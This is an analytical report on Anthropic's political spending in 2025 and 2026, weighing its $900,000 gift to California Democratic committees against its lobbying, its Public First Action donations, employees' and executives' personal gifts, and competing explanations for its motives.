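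## Comparing the gift with Anthropic's other political money

The $900,000 was a small part of what Anthropic spent on politics in 2025 and 2026. The company spent about seven times as much on lobbying in Washington and gave more than forty times as much to Public First Action, the nonprofit that advocates for AI safeguards. But no larger gift from Anthropic to a political party is publicly known.

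The ledger below lists the company's money first, then money that executives and employees gave from their own pockets.

| Channel | Amount | Whose money | What it could lawfully pay for | Party that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public First Action | $40 million | Company | Public education and policy work, but not candidates' elections | Neither directly |
| Federal lobbying, January 2025 to June 2026 | About $6.6 million | Company | Work to persuade Congress and federal agencies | Neither |
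| California Democratic committees | $750,000 | Company | Party work, within state and federal limits | Democrats |
| California ballot measure committee | $500,000 | Company | A campaign on a ballot measure, apparently on housing | Neither |
| Republican Attorneys General Association | $250,000 | Company | Electing Republican state attorneys general | Republicans |
| California get-out-the-vote group | $150,000 | Company | Turnout work | Unknown |
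| Super PAC Public First | $3.15 million | CEO and five employees | Independent expenditures in federal races | Both eligible, split unknown |
| Other super PACs | $995,000 | Employees | Independent expenditures in federal races | Mostly Democrats |
| Candidates for Congress | $780,000 | Employees | The candidates' campaigns | Democrats |
| Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor | About $470,000 | Employees | The candidate's campaign | Democrats |
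| AnthroPAC | $360,000 raised | Employees | Contributions to federal candidates | Both intended, split unknown |
| Tom Brown's Republican gifts | $255,300, and probably $25,000 more | Co-founder | A super PAC, a candidate for governor and local races | Republicans |
| Massachusetts campaigns | Over $64,000 | Employees | State candidates and committees | Unknown |

The company's rows total about $48 million, and the personal rows about $6 million. The California gifts are less than 2% of the company's total. But individuals supplied most of the money that could lawfully help candidates win. Only about $1.15 million of the company's money could lawfully be used that way, made up of the $900,000 in California and the $250,000 for the Republican attorneys general.

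The ledger is probably incomplete. The FEC's records cover federal elections, each state keeps records of its own elections, and some national political groups report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) instead. A company gift to a state party in Texas or New York would not appear in federal or California records.

### Public First Action and the restriction

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action in November 2025. It is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may do some election work as long as that isn't its main activity. It has three affiliated super PACs. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and the third is called Public First. The similar names cause a good deal of confusion, because Anthropic gave to the nonprofit, Public First Action, while Anthropic's CEO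 gave to the super PAC, Public First.

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for the nonprofit on February 12. It described the group as bipartisan and wrote of the policies it supported, "These policies aren't partisan." It mentioned no restriction on using the money in elections. Reuters reported the same day that the company would spend the $20 million "to back U.S. political candidates" who favored regulating AI.

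The restriction became public two months later, after Transformer asked Anthropic, which had won a Pentagon contract in July 2025, whether the donation complied with the federal ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson answered that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections".

In July the company described the restriction more broadly. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation and said neither donation could pay for efforts to elect or defeat a candidate at any level of government. The terms may have been that broad all along, and the spokesperson may have mentioned only the part Transformer had asked about. Anthropic and the nonprofit may instead have tightened them between April and July. The announcements don't include the agreement, so outsiders can't tell.

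The contractor ban gives Anthropic an obvious legal reason to keep its money out of federal races. Because the ban applies only to federal elections, it does not explain why the company would also keep money out of state and local races, and it did not prevent the gifts to California parties. According to the July wording, Anthropic kept its Public First Action money out of state races. About three months later, it gave $750,000 to party committees that work to elect state candidates.

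The restriction's practical effect depends on the nonprofit's other donors. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. At least some of the remaining $60 million could presumably pay for election work, leaving Anthropic's money for everything else.

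Tax lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep election work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million entirely on public education, it could therefore lawfully spend nearly $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Without Anthropic's donation, it would have to spend a similar amount from other sources on non-election work to do the same.

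This matters only if the group had enough unrestricted money to come near the limit, which is doubtful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that the three super PACs together had only about $1.8 million in cash. Leading the Future, the main super PAC on the other side of the AI debate, had $31 million. Transformer had concluded in April that the restriction probably left candidates who favored stronger safeguards with less support than people expected.

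It is also hard to separate education from campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer pointed out that the IRS would not necessarily treat this as political activity, because the advertisements didn't tell anyone how to vote. Most viewers would probably still have seen them as help for Gottheimer. Nobody outside the group knows whether Anthropic's money paid for them.

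### Whether the California gift broke a promise

The July statement covers only the two donations to Public First Action. Anthropic did not promise to keep the rest of its money out of elections, so the California gifts did not break the restriction.

Anthropic had already put company money into elections before its July announcement, though a reader could have concluded from the announcement that it did not do so at all. On May 6, 2026, the company gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA), which works to elect Republicans as the chief legal officers of their states. Moore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, found the gift in the group's IRS disclosures.

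The gift to the Republican association was Anthropic's first to either party's association of attorneys general. The disclosures Moore examined run through the end of June and show no gift from the company to the Democratic association. Google, Meta and Amazon each gave equal amounts to the two groups that spring, so Anthropic was unusual in giving only to the Republican one.

Anthropic had therefore given company money to a partisan organization before October, but October appears to be the first time it gave to a party's official committees. The $750,000 was three times the size of the Republican gift.

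The California gifts also differ from the approach Anthropic had described. In February the company wrote that Public First Action would work with Republicans, Democrats and independents "who share the same policy priorities". A group like that can be expected to choose politicians by their views on AI, while a party chooses them by whether they are Democrats and whether the race is close. Anthropic's money could therefore have helped a legislator who votes against every AI bill the company supports. The same is true of the money for the Republican attorneys general. These gifts are tied less closely than the $40 million to any particular AI policy, and more closely to the people who hold power in a state.

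### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying is the company's largest regular political expense. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million of federal lobbying for the first quarter of 2026. It had spent $360,000 in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent close to $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put the total for the first half of the year at more than $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025.

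Anthropic's $900,000 donation in California is about a quarter of what it spent on federal lobbying in those six months. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. If Anthropic's share of that total stayed the same, it spent roughly $2.4 million in the third quarter.

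Anthropic's lobbying concerned its troubles in Washington as much as its policy program. The first-quarter report lists export controls on chips and AI legislation. It also lists military procurement, "supply chain risk" and acceptable use policy, the central issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In the second quarter, company lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

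Anthropic spent much more on lobbying a Republican administration and Congress than it later gave to California Democrats. That lobbying doesn't favor a party, because a company has to lobby whoever is in office. The federal figures leave out any lobbying in Sacramento, which companies report to the state.

### Gifts by executives and employees

A personal gift is better evidence of what the giver wants than of what the company wants. Employees may disagree with their employer or give without telling it. If Dario Amodei's personal $1 million counts as Anthropic money, then the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave to the Leading the Future network should count as OpenAI money.

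Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gave his $1 million to the super PAC Public First in May 2026. The super PAC may spend it for or against candidates, which the company's donations to the affiliated nonprofit could not pay for. The two gifts are legally separate, but a candidate the super PAC helped would probably think of both as coming from Anthropic.

Five other employees gave the same super PAC more than $2 million. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page in its database of AI-related political money, puts total employee gifts to such groups and candidates at $5.29 million. About $790,000 of that went to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Alex Bores's unsuccessful run for Congress. Bores, a New York assemblymember, co-wrote the state's AI safety law.

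Employees also gave about $780,000 directly to seven Democratic candidates for Congress. Bores received $263,000, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law, received about $202,000. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* noted that both favored stricter AI rules than their opponents did. Many of the donors gave $7,000, the most one person may give a candidate for the primary and general elections combined.

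Some donors to the super PACs gave to both sides. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at the company, gave $100,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $100,000 to Defending Our Values. Such a split is more likely to come from someone who cares mainly about AI policy than from a committed partisan.

AnthroPAC, the employee-funded committee, had raised $360,074 in 384 contributions by October. Several dozen people gave the $5,000 annual maximum in a single contribution. Many others gave $416 at a time, about a twelfth of the maximum, probably through monthly payroll deductions. Bloomberg Government had reported that the committee would support both parties, but readers can't confirm that from a list of contributors. They would need to see where AnthroPAC sends the money.

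#### The gifts to Xavier Becerra

The largest known gifts from Anthropic employees in California state politics went to Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general. A dozen employees gave his campaign for governor about $470,000 shortly before the June primary, according to Paviour's *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks*.

The number suggests that all twelve gave the legal maximum. A donor could give a candidate for governor $39,200 per election in 2025–2026:

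12 × $39,200 = $470,400

A company has the same contribution limit as a person, so Anthropic could have given Becerra only $39,200 for the primary. Twelve of its employees each gave him that much, for a total of $470,400, more than half of what the company later gave to the party committees and the turnout group combined. Twelve people who gave the maximum to one candidate within a few weeks probably talked to each other or to the same fundraiser. There is no evidence that Anthropic organized or paid for the gifts, and state law would forbid it from secretly reimbursing the employees.

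Employees gave smaller amounts in other states. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that the donations came as the state's lawmakers were considering new AI safety rules.

#### Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, is the main exception among the company's known donors. He gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that helps Republicans win Senate seats. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, also found that he gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz attributes another gift of $25,000 to Brown, but with less certainty, because the form gives the donor's occupation only as "engineer". That money went to Project Red TX, which recruits Republican candidates for local office in Texas.

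Brown had given very little before, and only to Democrats. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found donations of $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a congressional candidate in Virginia in 2021 and $2,900 to one in Oregon in 2022. Brown's wife, the investor Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, about two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By then Brown was helping to repair the company's relations with the White House.

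Shultz concludes that Brown was rebranding himself at a convenient moment. The timing supports that reading, but Brown's politics may have changed, and a billionaire who had just bought a house in Washington would have had his own reasons to give. If Shultz is right, the gifts are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders wanted Republican allies, but poor evidence of Republican conviction at the company.

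Other Anthropic executives and employees gave to Blackburn, most of them in one week in late June, possibly at a fundraiser. Donors who favor AI safeguards had a reason to support her, because she had opposed an effort in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws.

### The case that Anthropic is partisan

Conservative critics who consider Anthropic partisan include the news site Breitbart and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI. Much of the evidence for this charge concerns the company's leaders. Amodei endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a since-deleted Facebook post. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reported in 2025 that Amodei had given more than $214,000 to Democratic candidates and committees. It also named two former Biden officials whom the company had hired for senior jobs.

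The company's lobbying report adds a little to this. It lists three lobbyists as new in the first quarter of 2026, two of whom had worked for Democrats in Congress and for the Biden administration. Anthropic then gave $750,000 of company money to Democratic committees in California four or five days before an election, and no matching gift to California Republicans is known.

This is reasonable evidence that many people at Anthropic prefer Democrats, but it doesn't establish that the company works for the party. Former officials mostly belong to one party or the other, and Anthropic did much of this hiring during or just after a Democratic administration.

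Sacks has separately accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture", meaning that it supports rules for its own advantage, for example because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. A company could do this with either party, so a count of Democratic donations would not show whether the accusation is true. Anthropic replied to this kind of criticism in its February announcement, arguing that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models and would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself.

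#### What the 99.8% figure counts

Critics often support the charge by saying that 99.8% of Anthropic's political donations went to Democrats, and one version of the claim puts total donations at $200 million. The percentage comes from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, but versions of the claim differ on whose donations it covers.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* gives a total of more than $611 million, which includes money from Anthropic's co-founders, board members, investors and employees, and from donors it associates with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and has many supporters in AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, accounts for $135 million of it. The total also includes money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the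 convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

Elsewhere the Bull Moose Project applies the same 99.8% to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees alone. *Anthropic's historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026) repeated that narrower version on November 18. The two groups of donors could have the same percentage by coincidence, but readers would need to see both calculations to confirm it.

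A total of $200 million almost certainly includes money from investors. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who sits on Anthropic's board, had given Democrats more than $20 million by 2025. With Amodei's earlier gifts and the $5.29 million in Transformer's database, the sum is about $26 million. The other $174 million or so would have to come from somebody else, and nobody has reported other founders or employees giving on that scale.

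The percentage may be accurate for the people it covers, but because it includes investors, it mostly describes the politics of a few very rich men with different degrees of connection to Anthropic. Hastings joined the board in May 2025, after making the gifts that critics count. Moskovitz was a major Democratic donor in his own right, and investors don't need a company's approval to give. Amodei's own $214,000 was about an eighth of one percent of the Examiner's 2025 total of $174 million.

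The narrower version also has trouble with Tom Brown. If 99.8% went to Democrats, at most 0.2% went to Republicans. Brown's gift to the Senate Leadership Fund would use up that entire share unless founders, board members and employees had together given at least:

$250,000 ÷ 0.002 = $125 million

The Bull Moose Project may have done its count before Brown gave the money. Shultz had reported the gift a month before Moynihan repeated the figure.

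#### What the known gifts add up to

A rough count of the employees' gifts in the ledger gives a less extreme result. About $2.1 million went to Democratic candidates or super PACs supporting them, and about $360,000 went to Republican ones, not counting the uncertain $25,000. About 85% of the money with a clear party therefore went to the Democratic side. Brown gave most of the Republican money, so his colleagues favored Democrats more than the total suggests.

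The count leaves out the $3.15 million for the super PAC Public First and the money in AnthroPAC, because either could have helped both parties. It also misses gifts to candidates and groups outside Transformer's database unless a journalist found them, so a complete count could be higher or lower.

No version of the 99.8% figure includes the company's own money, which is what Anthropic gave in California. The company's known gifts to party committees and partisan groups were $750,000 for Democrats and $250,000 for Republicans, or 75% Democratic. If the turnout group worked only for Democrats, the share rises to 78%. With so few gifts, one more could change these percentages a lot. Until the last week of October, the only known company gift of this kind was the one to the Republican attorneys general.

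Anthropic's defenders can also point to its $40 million donation to Public First Action, which is about forty times the company's direct partisan giving. The donation is good evidence that the company wanted allies in both parties on AI policy, but it doesn't show that both parties benefited equally, because that depends on which politicians the nonprofit praised and where it ran its advertisements.

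The Republican gift has a similar weakness, because a critic can reasonably call it damage control. Anthropic made it two months after suing the Pentagon, when it badly needed Republican goodwill. But a company that gives to Republicans when it needs their help and to Democrats in a state they govern looks more like an ordinary corporate donor than an arm of the Democratic Party.

Giving to both parties doesn't address objections to corporate political money in general. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticizes AI companies and investors for funding sympathetic candidates "regardless of political affiliation". It groups Anthropic with OpenAI, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and others who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, in what it calls an open effort to elect candidates. That description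 doesn't fit Anthropic's $40 million well if Public First Action kept to the restriction. It better fits the $250,000 for the Republican attorneys general and some of the money for California's Democrats.

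## Weighing the possible reasons for the gift

Even if Anthropic gave to California Democrats as an ordinary corporate donor would, the gift could plausibly have served any of five purposes: to shape AI law, to protect the company's business with the state, to offset other technology companies' political money, to stay on good terms with the governing party, or to oppose the Trump administration.

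The choice of Democrats over Republicans hardly helps to distinguish among these reasons. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in the California Legislature, so a company that wanted almost anything from the state would give mainly to them. More specific facts are better evidence, such as the week Anthropic chose, the committees it paid, and the gifts it could have made but apparently didn't.

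### AI law

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. The bill became law later that month and took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety and security protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

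Anthropic endorsed SB 53 late in the process. The state Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and Wiener had narrowed the bill to large developers days before the endorsement. But large business and technology groups still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous attempt, SB 1047, a year earlier. A major AI company's support was therefore useful to Wiener, who called Anthropic a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation.

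Anthropic did not simply want as much regulation as possible. Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because the tests it required could quickly become outdated. He thought SB 53 could go further, but said Anthropic already did what the bill required. Supporters can say that Anthropic is asking its rivals to meet a standard it meets itself. Critics can answer that the law puts little burden on Anthropic and may burden its rivals more. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill by dropping some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

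Anthropic also wrote in its endorsement that the federal government was the best place to regulate the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models), but that progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". As long as Congress doesn't act, the company has a reason to care who writes California's rules.

#### The bills of 2026

Legislators considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI in the two-year session that ended in 2026. They dealt with much more than catastrophic risks:

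- SB 300, by Senator Steve Padilla, would strengthen the state's law on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) analyzed it in January.
- SB 1074, another Wiener bill, aimed to curb the power of the largest technology companies over online marketplaces. It stalled in April when a Senate committee split 3–3, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026).
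- Newsom signed several bills on AI at work on September 30. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that they limit how employers can use AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers.
- About half a dozen bills concerned data centers, which Anthropic needs to train and run its models.

Anthropic's positions on these bills are unconfirmed, but two kinds of public record would help establish them. Companies that lobby in California have to list the bills they lobbied on, though not which side they took. Legislative committees' bill analyses usually end with a list of the organizations that registered support or opposition.

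None of these bills was still pending when Anthropic made the gift on October 29 or 30. The legislative session was over, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) noted that the governor's deadline for signing bills had passed on September 30. The gift therefore came too late to influence any vote or signature in 2026. The new Legislature first meets on December 7, so no bills had yet been introduced for the next session. Anthropic could have been rewarding past decisions or preparing for future ones, since more bills on AI and data centers are likely in 2027.

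A company trying to influence a particular bill would also probably have chosen different recipients. The 3–3 vote on SB 1074 shows that a few legislators can decide a bill's fate, and Anthropic could have given each of those legislators $5,900 directly. Meta did something similar in August 2025, when it gave up to $5,900 each to 20 incumbents from both parties. Anthropic is not known to have given company money to any individual California legislator.

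Party money can still reach people who later decide AI bills. In 2018 the San Francisco party gave $15,000 to Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee when it took up the chatbot bill in January 2026. But no donor in 2018 could have planned that. A gift to a party is better suited to building goodwill with whoever ends up in power than to winning a particular vote.

Anthropic had a reason to look for new allies in Sacramento. Wiener was running for Congress with another $3 million in support from Public First Action, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). If he won, the Legislature would lose the author of both SB 1047 and SB 53. A general interest in future AI law is therefore a plausible reason for the gift, but payment for a specific bill is not.

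### State business

Anthropic also sells to the state. On June 29, 2026, Newsom's office announced an agreement that lets state agencies, cities and counties buy Claude at half price, with training and technical support. Maxwell (2026) reported in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* that the Department of Motor Vehicles was already using Claude to improve customer service, and that the Department of Health Care Services was already using it for internal work. Claude was set to be the first AI productivity tool available to every state agency through a new central portal.

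The state released no estimate of the cost, so nobody outside the deal can say how much Anthropic stands to earn. The revenue might matter less than having public employees use Anthropic's product, because once thousands of them have learned it, a competitor will find it harder to replace.

If the agreement were the main reason for the gift, the money would probably have arrived close to a decision about the agreement and gone to people with some control over buying. The gift came four months after the announcement. Agencies under the governor decide what software to buy, and party committees have no part in it. Newsom was about to leave office, so his successor's appointees will decide how much the state uses Claude from January. That gives Anthropic a reason to want a friendly relationship with the next administration, which Democrats were likely to run, but a gift to the Siskiyou County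 party is a strange way to get one.

#### Whether a contractor may give to a party

California has no general counterpart to the federal ban on political gifts by government contractors. Its main rule is the Levine Act, section 84308 of the Government Code, which covers contracts, licenses and permits. While an agency is deciding on a contract, and for 12 months afterward, a company seeking the contract may not give more than $500 to any agency official who takes part in the decision. The official may not ask for or accept more than that.

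The rule has large gaps. It doesn't cover competitively bid contracts. It also exempts the Legislature and statewide elected officers such as the governor, unless they are acting as members of another agency's board.

The Levine Act restricts contractors' gifts to officials, so it doesn't by itself stop a contractor from giving to a party committee. It can still apply to an official who asks for the gift, because the ban on asking covers money for any committee, not just the official's own campaign. For example, if a county supervisor voted in August to buy Claude for the county without competitive bidding, she could not lawfully ask Anthropic in October to give $45,000 to the county party.

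That example is hypothetical. No evidence has emerged that any of the five counties bought Claude in this way, or that an official involved in a purchase asked for money. But the agreement covers counties and cities, and local officials often help their party raise money, so the possibility is worth checking. County board agendas and minutes would show any vote on such a contract.

The agreement with the state therefore did not by itself make the gifts unlawful, but it gave Anthropic another reason to want good relations with California's leaders.

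### A counterweight to other technology companies

Several of Anthropic's competitors spent far more on California politics than it did, and at least one wanted weaker AI rules. Anthropic might have given to the party to offset their influence.

Johnson and Kimelman found that spending on the Assembly and State Senate races had passed $128 million by October 29, up from $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. Technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups active in those races, and fully or partly funded five of the ten political committees that spent the most. The large donors included Google, Meta, Uber, Chris Larsen and Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

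Multiplying the 20% by the $128 million would give a misleading figure of about $26 million, because the 20% is a share of the money groups received and the $128 million is money spent. After the election, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) put spending by Silicon Valley companies and investors at $50 million or more.

#### What Google and Meta paid for

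Meta moved $20 million in July 2025 to a committee it had created to support candidates who favored fewer AI regulations, according to Route Fifty's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Meta said it wanted to elect candidates of either party who "support and defend the American tech industry". By the end of that year, Meta and Google had also each given $5 million to California Leads, which later backed moderate Democrats.

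Google's aims are easier to see in its lobbying. In 2024 it spent $10 million to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism. In 2025 it spent more than $3.5 million lobbying on subjects including generative AI. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying the state that year, its highest total since it began in 2010. In its first year of reporting state lobbying, Anthropic reported a little over $200,000. OpenAI reported about $155,000.

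Critics call the gift an attempt to buy the Legislature. Jeremy Mack of the Phoenix Project, which tracks political money in the San Francisco Bay Area, told CalMatters (in an article republished by Route Fifty) that it was cheaper for companies to "buy out the politicians" than to fight them later. Catherine Bracy, founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, said legislators worry that a company with a large political fund will spend it against them at the next election, so the company can influence them without spending the money.

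The industry replies that technology companies are speaking up for themselves, like any other interest group, against a growing number of state rules that could hold back innovation. The comparison is fair on total spending. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent about $39 million to influence state politics in 2025, and oil and gas companies spent about the same on lobbying and campaign contributions combined. But this won't satisfy critics who think oil companies also have too much influence.

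#### Comparing the sums

Party contributions and money for independent expenditures do different things, so the table keeps them apart.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Party contributions** | | | |
| Anthropic | California Democratic Party | $525,000 | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Five county parties | $225,000 | October 2026 |
| Meta | California Democratic Party | $150,000 | August 2025 |
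| Coinbase | California Democratic Party | $60,000 | 2025 |
| **Money mainly for independent expenditures** | | | |
| Meta | Its own committee | $20 million | July 2025 |
| Meta | California Leads | $5 million | 2025 |
| Google | California Leads | $5 million | 2025 |
| Anthropic | None known | $0 | |

Anthropic gave the state party three and a half times as much as Meta did, although Meta may have given again in 2026. The lower half of the table shows $25 million from Meta and nothing from Anthropic. Comparing the companies' combined totals would be misleading because they mostly bought different things. Meta's committee can choose its own targets, which a donor to a party can't do.

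A gift to a party also doesn't carry the threat that Bracy described. A Democratic legislator has no reason to fear that the California Democratic Party will spend Anthropic's money against her because she voted for an AI bill the company disliked. At most, she might hope that the party would defend her if Meta's committee attacked her for supporting an AI bill.

That hope is the best case for the counterweight explanation. The party could use the gift to protect Democrats who voted for AI rules, without Anthropic running its own advertisements. But the company gave the money with four or five days left in the campaign. Technology interests had spent tens of millions of dollars on the June primaries alone, according to KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*. A company that wanted to offset this spending would have done much better to start in the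 spring.

The party also could not be relied on to oppose technology money. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* described committees that mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. In those races, the party and the technology companies might well want the same candidate to win. A Meta-funded committee supported Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember who won an Assembly seat. If the Fresno county party spent any of Anthropic's $45,000 on her, Anthropic helped a candidate whom Meta's money also supported.

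If Anthropic had wanted to influence a contested race, the North Bay would have been a better place to give. KQED's *In This North Bay Assembly Race, Big Tech and Labor Battle* reported on a contest there in which Jackie Elward, a labor organizer, told her volunteers that the choice was between workers and corporations. None of Anthropic's gifts went to a county party in the North Bay. This is only modest evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to influence such a race, because a county party can send money to a candidate anywhere in the state.

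Google competes with Anthropic in AI, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. Both companies therefore have an interest in Anthropic's success, even if they disagree about California's AI rules.

### Goodwill toward the governing party

Companies often give to the party in power so that officials will know who they are and return their calls, even when they want nothing in particular at the time. Such a gift tends to come when the party asks for it, go to the party's official committees, and arrive without a public explanation. Anthropic's gifts to the party went to official committees and came without a public explanation, and parties press donors hardest in the last week of October.

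They also fit the company's $250,000 gift to the Republican Attorneys General Association, whose members hold power in many other states. Meta, Coinbase and Kalshi gave to the California Democratic Party too, and they have little in common except that the state regulates them or might regulate them.

The county gifts support the same explanation. The choice of Siskiyou suggests that legislative leaders or their fundraisers gave Anthropic a list of committees. If they did, the company may have agreed mainly to please the people who asked.

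The size of the gift is harder to explain. Anthropic gave the state party nearly nine times as much as Coinbase did in 2025, and the whole $900,000 was roughly four times what Anthropic spent lobbying the state that year. In Washington, by contrast, it spent much more on lobbying than on partisan gifts. One possible reason is that Anthropic was new to Sacramento, where Meta had lobbied for 15 years, and a newcomer can make itself known faster with one large gift than with years of meetings. It is also possible that nobody at the company considered $900,000 a large sum.

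If Anthropic had wanted to build goodwill with particular officials, a more personal option was a behested payment, which is a donation to a charity or other nonprofit made at a California official's request. Meta made 34 of these in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. According to Route Fifty, Newsom's spokesperson said that such payments don't influence the governor or any state decision. Officials have to report the larger payments, so readers can check those reports for Anthropic's name.

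A gift meant to build goodwill can still be a bid for influence. Sean McMorris of Common Cause California argued that wealthy interests are "still, to some degree, buying influence" even when their candidates lose. Companies seek goodwill because they expect to need it, and Anthropic would likely use it on matters including AI law and state contracts.

### Opposition to the Trump administration

Anthropic spent much of 2026 in conflict with the federal government. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk early in the year, after a dispute over military use of its models, and the company sued. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over national security concerns. Anthropic could therefore have good reasons to want the president's party to lose the midterms.

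The gift's timing doesn't fit this motive well. During the worst months of the dispute, the company's only known gift to a partisan group was the one to the Republican attorneys general. By October relations had improved. The government had lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after the company added safeguards (video accompanying Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). On September 29 Amodei stood beside Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, at a press briefing outside the White House after a meeting on AI.

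Nine days later, Anthropic was hiring for a program to advise presidential candidates on AI policy before the 2028 election. According to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026), the company wanted to reach "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties". Its co-founder Tom Brown was donating to Republicans in the same period. Anthropic was making such an effort with Republicans that it had little to gain from protesting against their president.

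Giving to the California Democratic Party would also have been an inefficient way to hurt Trump. The midterm contest that mattered most to him was for Congress, and federal law kept most of Anthropic's party money out of it. Control of the California Legislature was not in doubt.

Some facts support this explanation. Many people at Anthropic, including Amodei, have favored Democrats in their own giving. The party's largest ballot campaign opposed Proposition 39, on voter identification, which Trump has promoted nationally. The $150,000 for the turnout group could have helped Democratic candidates for Congress if the group worked in contested districts. The gift also carried some risk, since the administration could have taken it as an insult just as relations were recovering. Anthropic may have accepted the risk because its leaders cared about the result, or because they thought nobody in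 Washington would mind a gift to a state party.

A milder version of this motive fits better. California's government signed an agreement to use Claude in the same month that the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its best models. The company could reasonably have concluded that it needed at least one friendly government, and given money to the party that ran California's. But the motive would then be to build goodwill with California Democrats, and the federal dispute would be a reason for wanting it.

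### What the timing and the recipients favor

The timing counts against the idea that Anthropic gave the money as part of a deal over a pending bill, because no bill was pending. It also counts against the idea that Anthropic was trying to offset Meta's and Google's spending, most of which came earlier, or that it was protesting at the height of the dispute with Washington. The timing fits a year-end request from the party or preparation for the Legislature that takes office in December.

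The choice of county parties is strong evidence that a party fundraiser designed the gift, because a fundraiser is more likely than an AI company to have drawn up that list. A fundraiser would have drawn up the same list for a donor with any of the five motives, so it is weak evidence about why Anthropic agreed to the gift.

The best explanation is therefore ordinary goodwill, probably after a request. The timing and recipients don't distinguish this motive from a long-term interest in AI law or state contracts, because the same people will decide on both and the gift would help with either. Anthropic's executives may not have distinguished between these motives themselves. If the company did have such an interest, it was more likely in AI law than in contracts, since Anthropic had taken a public position on AI law and the Legislature can affect its whole business, not just its sales to the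 state.

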